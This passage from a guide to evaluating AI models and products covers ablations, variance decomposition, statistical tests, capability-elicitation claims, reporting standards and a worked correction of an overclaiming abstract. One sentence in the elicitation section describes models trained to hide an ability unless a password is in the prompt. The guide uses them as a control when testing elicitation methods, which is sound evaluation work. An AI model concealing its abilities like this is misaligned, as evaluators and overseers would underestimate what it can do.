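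Removing a component may also cause only a small loss because the component rarely or never ran. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested agents on medical tasks. In the commercial and open-source scaffolds they used, the step that summarises a long conversation activated in only 2% to 5% of runs, so removing it could hardly have affected the results. They then built their own scaffold with a tighter limit on the model's input. Removing the summaries from that scaffold lowered Qwen3.6's success rate on browser tasks by 39 percentage points, because the conversation outgrew the limit in most runs. Developers should log how often a component runs before they interpret its ablation.

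If each component is either on or off, two components have four combinations, five have 32, and nine layers would have 512. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require several facts, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.284 with tool use alone and 0.210 with all five components. F1 here is based on word overlap with the correct answer.

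Whether structured reasoning seemed to help depended on which system Liu started with. Removing it from the full agent lowered the score from 0.210 to 0.142, but adding it to tool use alone also lowered the score, from 0.284 to 0.217. These scores come from one run of 100 questions. Over ten runs, adding it to tool use lowered the score by only 0.018, which chance could explain. None of the 20 largest reversals that Liu examined is individually significant after correction for the number of tests.

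Liu concludes that developers can't rely on adding components one at a time. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, Liu says, this method would stop at tool use alone, with 22% accuracy, and miss the best combination, with 43%. The paper's table contradicts this, because adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%. A simple sum of five separate effects also predicted scores on the multi-fact questions better than a formula that included interactions between pairs. There is firmer evidence that the full set of components can do worse than a smaller set, at least for a small model. In ten runs, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and the full agent 0.177 (p = 0.023). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two were practically equal, at 0.396 and 0.398.

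Even an exact Shapley value can credit the wrong thing. Tool use had by far the largest value in Liu's test (0.177), but that component also contained the command for submitting an answer, so some of that value came from giving the agent a way to answer at all.

Developers who can't test every combination can test the bare model, the full product, each component alone and the full product without each component. For five components, that takes 12 conditions instead of 32. If a component contributes about as much to the bare model as it does to the full product, the order in which components are added probably matters little. If the two contributions differ, the developer can test more combinations that include that component. Developers may need to check the result again after changing the model. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) found that the Shapley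 values shifted when the researchers replaced the default model, although the rankings of the models they were testing stayed largely the same.

### Many models and many scaffolds

Simple averages work for a complete two-by-two test. Larger comparisons often have missing combinations, repeated answers and questions of very different difficulty, and a mixed-effects model can handle all of these together. For each answer, it adds an overall level to the effects of the language model, the scaffold, the interaction between them and the question. The usual version for right-or-wrong answers then converts the total into a probability of being right.

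The word "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed and random effects. Fixed effects belong to the particular conditions the evaluator wants to compare, such as five named models, while random effects belong to things the evaluator treats as a sample from a larger set, such as questions. The choice determines how far the result extends. In their audit of chatbots, Wang and colleagues treated the nine benchmarks as a sample when they estimated the average gap in accuracy, so that estimate is meant to extend to similar benchmarks. They treated the nine as fixed when they analyzed the consistency of repeated answers, so that result covers only those nine.

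Starace used a mixed-effects model to test for an interaction between models and scaffolds on GAIA. He fitted one version in which each scaffold helps all models equally and another in which its effect can vary from model to model. The second fitted far better (p < 0.0001), however he treated the faulty runs. He concludes that results from two models in different scaffolds are close to uninterpretable as a comparison of the models.

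Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how well agent leaderboards rank models once such interactions are taken into account. They used nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, from 0 to 1. For rankings of models it is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

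M is the variance between models, MT is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, and MS is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others. R is the remaining variance, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds.

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. Suppose M and MS are both 4 and the evaluator uses two scaffolds. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed 4 / (4 + 4/2), or 0.67. With eight scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.89.

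Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153. A leaderboard can therefore be good evidence about which system to buy but poor evidence about which model is better. The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. When Hardy and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, they couldn't tell whether models or scaffolds varied more, which casts further doubt on Gundlach and colleagues' claim that scaffolds explain more of the variation.

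Wang, Zhao and Ding tested each of five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds, running every combination three times on 107 medical tasks. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The scaffolds often differed in whether the agent answered at all. On the calculation and record-search tasks, answer rates differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds, while scores on questions that every scaffold answered usually differed by 2 to 6 points.

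A variance share depends on which models and scaffolds are in the test, so the 58% should not be read as the model's share of the credit. If the test used five nearly identical models, the model's share would be close to zero, even if every correct answer depended on the model's knowledge. In the study's searches through long patient histories, changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold when all five models were included, but less when only the three models in the main results were included.

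### Equivalence and many comparisons

To show that two conditions are equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show this. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The usual method then runs two tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero.

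For the full products of A and B, that interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2 points. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator has too little data to conclude that the products are equivalent, and had too little in the earlier test to conclude that they differ. If the gap stayed at 1 point, about 2,400 questions would be enough to show equivalence. Widening the margin to 4 points would also produce a pass, so the evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the result.

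A difference can also be real but too small to matter. In Gringras's study, ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small enough to count as equivalent to no change under the two-point margin.

Running many tests creates false findings. The chatbot audit ran 63 tests, comparing seven systems on nine benchmarks. If no real differences existed, about three would still be significant at the 5% level. The two common corrections both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest.

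| | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The chance of even one false finding | The expected share of false findings among those reported |
| Threshold for the smallest of 63 p-values | 0.05 / 63 = 0.0008 | 0.05 × 1 / 63 = 0.0008 |
| Threshold for the tenth smallest | 0.05 / 54 = 0.0009 | 0.05 × 10 / 63 = 0.0079 |
| How it decides | Accepts results in order and stops at the first failure | Finds the last result that passes and accepts it and all smaller ones |

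Holm suits a few tests that a decision depends on, and Gringras used it for the three main scaffold comparisons. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a wide search for differences worth a closer look, and Wang and colleagues used it for their 63 tests. If it flags 20 differences, about one may be false. Neither method can correct for tests that the evaluator ran but left out, so the count of tests has to include every prompt, scaffold and scoring rule that could have produced the headline result.

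### When a failure shows that a model can't do something

A low score shows that a model failed under certain conditions. Claiming that the model can't do the task requires evidence that it still fails when those conditions are as favourable as possible. Cognitive scientists call an underlying ability "competence" and its expression on a particular occasion "performance". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails a test because it can't reply in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the relevant ability.

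The claim needs three kinds of support:

- **Correct inputs.** The model received everything it needed in a form it could use. A model may fail to count the letters in "strawberry" because its input contains pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out. Spelling out the word letter by letter would test this. For a medicine label, the evaluator should check the image after all resizing, and for a document question, supply the right passage directly.
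- **Strong elicitation.** The evaluator tried several prompts, the highest reasoning effort, enough tokens and any tools that the claim allows. Guidance that METR (2024) published says to use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold, and to sort the remaining failures into "spurious" ones with an easy fix and "real" ones without.
- **Checked scoring.** A person read the failed replies and confirmed that they were wrong, so the failures don't come from a missed answer, a faulty key or an error message.

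A control helps with all three. If another model, or a person given the same inputs, succeeds through the same software, the task is possible and the software can recognise a right answer. The elicitation method needs a control too. *The Elicitation Game* describes models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because these models are known to have the ability, a method that fails to bring it out can't be trusted to prove that another model lacks it.

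Even strong elicitation can't fully prove that a model lacks an ability. The same work notes that people have sometimes found hidden abilities long after a model's release. Further training on examples of the task is one of the stronger methods, but *when does capability elicitation bound risk* gives ordinary reasons why it might fail. There may be too few examples, or the model may do better with a strategy unlike the human one it is learning to copy. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that fails all 60 independent attempts could still have a success rate of about 5%.

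The opposite mistake is to dismiss real failures as spurious. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that this overestimates what a model can do. Rerunning only the failed items has the same effect. In the invented example, bare A got 150 questions wrong, and the product fixed 110 of them. An evaluator who used the product for just those 150 would report 92% instead of 90%, because they would miss the 10 questions that bare A got right and the product gets wrong. Any fix has to apply to every item. If a fix supplies part of the solution, such as a hint about which drug interaction to look for, the evaluator should credit the hint.

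The claim should also name the model version and the test conditions. "This version, without tools and at its highest reasoning effort, solved none of 60 problems with any of five prompts" is a claim others can test. Replacing the version with "AI" makes the claim much broader. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 12,668 papers and found that the median paper's models were about 10 points behind the best model available at the time of testing, on an index compiled by Epoch AI. The gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that stated their test date, so uncertainty about dates may have inflated the larger figure. Both figures show that published failures often concern models that were already behind the best available.

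### What outsiders can learn about a closed product

Only the developer can run every combination of a closed product's parts. An outsider can still measure several useful differences, but each has more than one cause.

| Comparison | What it measures | What remains combined |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' products | Which one answers these questions better | The models and all the engineering |
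| A product and the closest API model | The total effect of moving from one to the other | Weights, prompts, settings, tools and filters |
| One product with a feature on and off | The effect of that switch in that product | Any hidden prompt or routing that changes with it |
| Two models on the same product's menu | The difference between the menu choices | The models and any settings that change with them |

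People most often over-interpret the second comparison. Suppose A scores 70% through the API and 90% in the product. The engineering may have added all 20 points. But if the product secretly runs a newer version of A that would score 78% through the API, the engineering added only 12. Both explanations predict the same two scores, so testing with more questions can't show which is right.

Rebuilding the product through the API doesn't fully solve the problem either. If adding a copied system prompt raises the API score to 90%, the prompt may be the cause, but a different prompt and a newer model could have produced the same score. Wang and colleagues found that copied prompts didn't close the gap. They write that researchers who can't change individual layers can't distinguish a new model version from revised instructions or another hidden change.

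An outsider would need the provider to confirm the model version and let testers switch the layers one at a time to separate these causes. A developer who plans to build on the API needs that access, because the API provides none of the product's 20-point gain unless the cause is in the model itself. A customer choosing between two finished products can do without it, because the scores of 90% and 91% already measure how well each product performs.

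## What a report should state and how to judge it

Readers can use a score of 90% only if they know what the evaluators tested, when and under which settings. Several bodies have published standards for reporting these details, but none of those below is binding on universities or newspapers.

### What the standards require

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and took comments on it until March 31. The guide is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, government institutes from nine countries and the EU published their own voluntary guide through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language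 Models* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft version.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. Companies don't have to follow it, but they do have to comply with the EU's AI Act, and following the Code is one way to show that they do. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

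| Standard | Legal force | Settings and elicitation | Model or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | Comparable tests that resemble real use, at a reasonable cost | Models and agents, with a focus on what models can do |
| International Network's guide | Voluntary | Record settings, host and safeguards; tune prompts on separate questions | Models; leaves out agents, tests of safeguards and how to interpret results |
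| EU Code, safety and security chapter | One way to comply with a binding law | State-of-the-art elicitation that also matches the model's expected use | Providers of the most advanced models |

The EU chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Its drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. A company that builds a medicine app on another company's model would normally fall outside the chapter, although other parts of the AI Act may apply.

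The chapter takes into account the software around a model. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises it as requiring elicitation to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the setting in which the provider expects people to use it. One test may not match both, because a skilled attacker might fine-tune the model and build a custom scaffold, while most customers will use the provider's chatbot without modifying it.

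According to the International Network, evaluators should always score models in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits a model badly gives little information about what that model can do.

The Network suggests that evaluators who tune their prompts on a separate set of questions start with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a 500-question benchmark, that could leave only 100 questions for the final score. At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval would then be about ±8 points, compared with ±3.5 points for all 500. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. Evaluators who try only a few prompts can set aside far fewer questions for tuning.

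The Network also recommends a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, and suggests using it to check that a host isn't serving a degraded model. Five questions are too few for that, because a model whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% through some fault would still get at least four right about a third of the time.

The Network's guide doesn't tell evaluators to record the subscription plan, the account's history or the model that a chatbot's router chose, all of which matter in a product test. NIST has started to address whole systems separately. In August 2026, it released AI 200-2, a draft framework for evaluating AI systems, and took comments until October 6 (NIST, 2026).

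*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on AI 800-2, urges NIST to make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. This would also help with testing products, since Wang and colleagues found that chatbots were less consistent than the matching APIs.

### What published results leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor checked how often researchers report such details. The September 2026 version of their audit, *Frontier Lag*, covers 18,574 papers published since 2022, and they obtained the full text of 4,766. They used a language model to extract the details and compared its output with human coding on a sample.

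Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test. Of 524 papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, 111 (21.2%) stated whether reasoning was on. Papers in leading journals do better on some details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers in top journals, of which 96.9% named the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt, and only 6.3% reported on web access. When a paper doesn't report on web access, readers can't tell whether the model answered from memory or looked up the answer.

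Vague model names also affected the audit itself. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, it recorded the best model tested as GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 33 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT" without a version, which the audit treats by default as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, although ChatGPT had been running newer models for years. When Gringras and Salahshoor assigned models by date instead, the median gap between the tested model and the best one available fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points on Epoch AI's index, so the unclear names explain a small part of the gap.

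They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. These conclusions cover models that the researchers hadn't tested, though they could still be true, because the best available model might have failed the same test.

A detail also has to be precise enough for someone else to use. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) looked for the digest of each benchmark's container. A container is a packaged copy of the software that the agent works in, and a digest is a code that identifies one exact copy. If a benchmark's instructions described the container but gave no digest, the auditor recorded the digest as missing. Two teams that follow such instructions months apart could end up with different software.

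AI companies also change their methods between releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and switched reasoning off. For Claude Opus 4.6, it switched reasoning back on and averaged 25 runs. For Opus 4.7, it averaged five runs at maximum reasoning effort. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI used 477 of the tasks.

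Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, whereas leaving out tasks can. A model that solves 400 of 477 tasks scores 83.9%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 80.0% to 84.6%, depending on the missing 23. Switching reasoning on can also change the score, but nobody can calculate by how much from the published results. A company that changes its method should therefore rerun its previous model with the new method, so that readers can see how much of the improvement came from the model.

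### When old scores stop being comparable

Benchmarks change too. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version number has indicated what evaluators should do with existing results. The table applies this rule to an invented benchmark for the label-reading app.

| Part of the number that changes | What changed | What to do with old results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools or the agent's computing resources | Run the test again | Replacing blurred photographs |
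| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The scoring | Rescore the saved results | Accepting "0.5 g" as equal to "500 mg" |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation and other details that don't affect scores | Keep the scores | Correcting a typo in the benchmark's description |

Under this rule, the update after version 3.0 became 4.0 rather than 3.1, so scores from the two versions don't belong in the same ranking.

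The International Network suggests a similar three-part number for evaluation code, but uses the third part for bug fixes. This is less helpful to readers because fixing a bug in an extractor can change a score by tens of points, and under the Network's scheme it could look like a minor repair. Terminal-Bench's developers would change the second part, so readers would know that the old scores need recalculating.

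Neither scheme tracks changes to the product under test. A chatbot's provider can change the hidden prompt while the benchmark stays at version 4.0.0, and anyone who wants a current score then has to rerun the test. If only the product's extractor changes, its developer can run the model's saved replies through the new extractor, but an outsider doesn't have those replies and has to repeat the whole test.

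### Who can inspect the hidden layers

To find out which model a chatbot used, an outside evaluator needs access to the model and the product's internal settings, information about how they work, and enough time to test them. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define that term. It also requires independent external evaluations. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can skip them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

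Two companies widened access voluntarily in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

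People with this kind of access could, in principle, check a chatbot's weights and switch off its layers, if the terms allow it. Comparing METR to bank examiners is also generous to Anthropic, because examiners have legal powers and METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

A provider may redact the prompt or routing rule that explains a result, and readers then have to trust the evaluator's account of it. The product may also change before a delayed report comes out. Evaluators should therefore state when they ran the test, what kind of information the provider removed and whether it asked for a delay.

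### A one-page checklist

Evaluators can use the left column when they write a report, and readers can use the right one to judge it. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry for a layer the evaluator couldn't inspect. Leaving the entry out is worse, because readers may assume the evaluator checked the layer.

| What to state | What a reader should ask |
|---|---|
| The claim, and the model, product or users it covers | Do the title and conclusion make the same claim? |
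| The endpoint, product or agent tested, with the plan and type of account | Is this what the claim is about? |
| Model names requested and returned, host and test dates | Could the model have changed during the test? |
| Full prompt, reasoning effort, token limit and other settings | Did the settings put one model at a disadvantage? |
| Search, memory, tools and filters, each marked on, off or unknown | Could the product have found the answer key, or blocked the question? |
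| Scaffold version, computing resources and retries | Did every model get the same help? |
| Every setup tried, and the questions used to choose between them | Did the evaluator pick the best score after seeing the results? |
| Source and number of questions, and the benchmark's version | Do the questions resemble the real task? |
| Scoring rule, any judge's prompt, and error rates from a check by hand | Would another reasonable rule change the result? |
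| Failed, blocked and cut-off replies | Did the evaluator count them as wrong answers? |
| Number of runs and comparisons, with confidence intervals | Could chance explain the difference? |
| Access, funding and the provider's rights over publication | What could the evaluator not see or publish? |

A missing entry matters more when it could change the conclusion. For example, an unreported temperature may matter little if the evaluator repeated a multiple-choice test many times and got nearly identical results. But an unreported search setting could account for the whole score in a test of recent medical rules.

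### The strongest claim each test allows

Starace describes scores from a single scaffold as "scaffold-conditional estimates", meaning that they hold for the model in that scaffold. Scores from a single prompt or a single type of account are limited in the same way. Each sentence in the table is justified only if the evaluator has checked the scoring and any difference is larger than chance would explain. The numbers in the table are invented.

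| Test design | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| One prompt through the API | "With this prompt and these settings, this version answered 69% of our questions correctly." |
| Several prompts and tools through the API, with the final score on fresh questions | "This version can answer about 85% of questions like these with the best setup we found, and a better setup might do more." |
| The same, with no successes and a working control | "This version solved none of our 60 problems in any setup we tried." |
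| Two models with the same questions, settings and scaffold | "In this scaffold, model A did better than model B on these questions." |
| A product through its own interface, with new accounts | "That week, the product answered 72% of our questions correctly for new accounts on this plan." |
| A product through a sample of real users' accounts | "The users in our sample received correct answers to 66% of these questions." |
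| A product and the closest API model | "The product scored 6 points lower than the API model, and we don't know which layer was responsible." |
| A product with one feature switched on and off | "Switching search on, along with anything that changes with it, raised the score by 5 points." |
| A developer's test with one component removed | "Removing retrieval from this version of the product lowered its accuracy by 15 points." |
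| Two confirmed models, each bare and in the same product | "On these questions, the product added 20 points to model A's score and 11 to model B's." |

None of these designs supports a claim about "AI" in general. A study of many current models and products could support a broader claim, but its report would still need to name the models and give the test period.

### Correcting an abstract that claims too much

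Suppose a study has this abstract:

> We tested a leading AI chatbot on 200 questions about medicine doses. It gave the wrong dose 31% of the time. AI cannot be trusted with questions about medicines, and patients should not use it.

According to the methods section, the researchers sent each question once to model A's endpoint in June 2026, with one prompt and no search. They didn't state the reasoning effort. A pattern rule scored 138 answers as correct and 62 as wrong.

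The checklist reveals four problems. The researchers tested an endpoint, but the abstract is about a chatbot. They left out a setting that could have changed the score. They scored 62 replies as wrong, but 14 of these had been cut off at the token limit before giving a dose. Finally, nobody had checked the pattern rule. When the researchers read the other 48 replies, they found that 10 gave the correct dose in words, such as "two tablets", which the rule had missed. They found no mistakes among the 138 replies scored as correct.

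The model gave the right dose in 148 of 186 completed replies and the wrong one in 38, so the error rate is 20.4%, not 31%. The researchers should rerun the 14 questions whose replies were cut off, using a higher token limit, or report them separately.

In the table of permitted claims, this study belongs in the first row. After looking up the reasoning effort in their logs, the researchers could write:

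> In June 2026, we sent 200 questions about medicine doses to model A through its API, once each, with one prompt, default reasoning effort and no search. The model gave the wrong dose in 38 of 186 completed replies (20%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 26%). Another 14 replies reached the token limit before giving a dose. We did not test a chatbot.

Advice to patients would need much more evidence, including how the chatbot itself performs, how dangerous the wrong doses were, and how often patients make mistakes with the leaflet in the box. But the corrected abstract is useful to a developer planning to build a medicine app on this endpoint without search, because one wrong dose in five is far too many.
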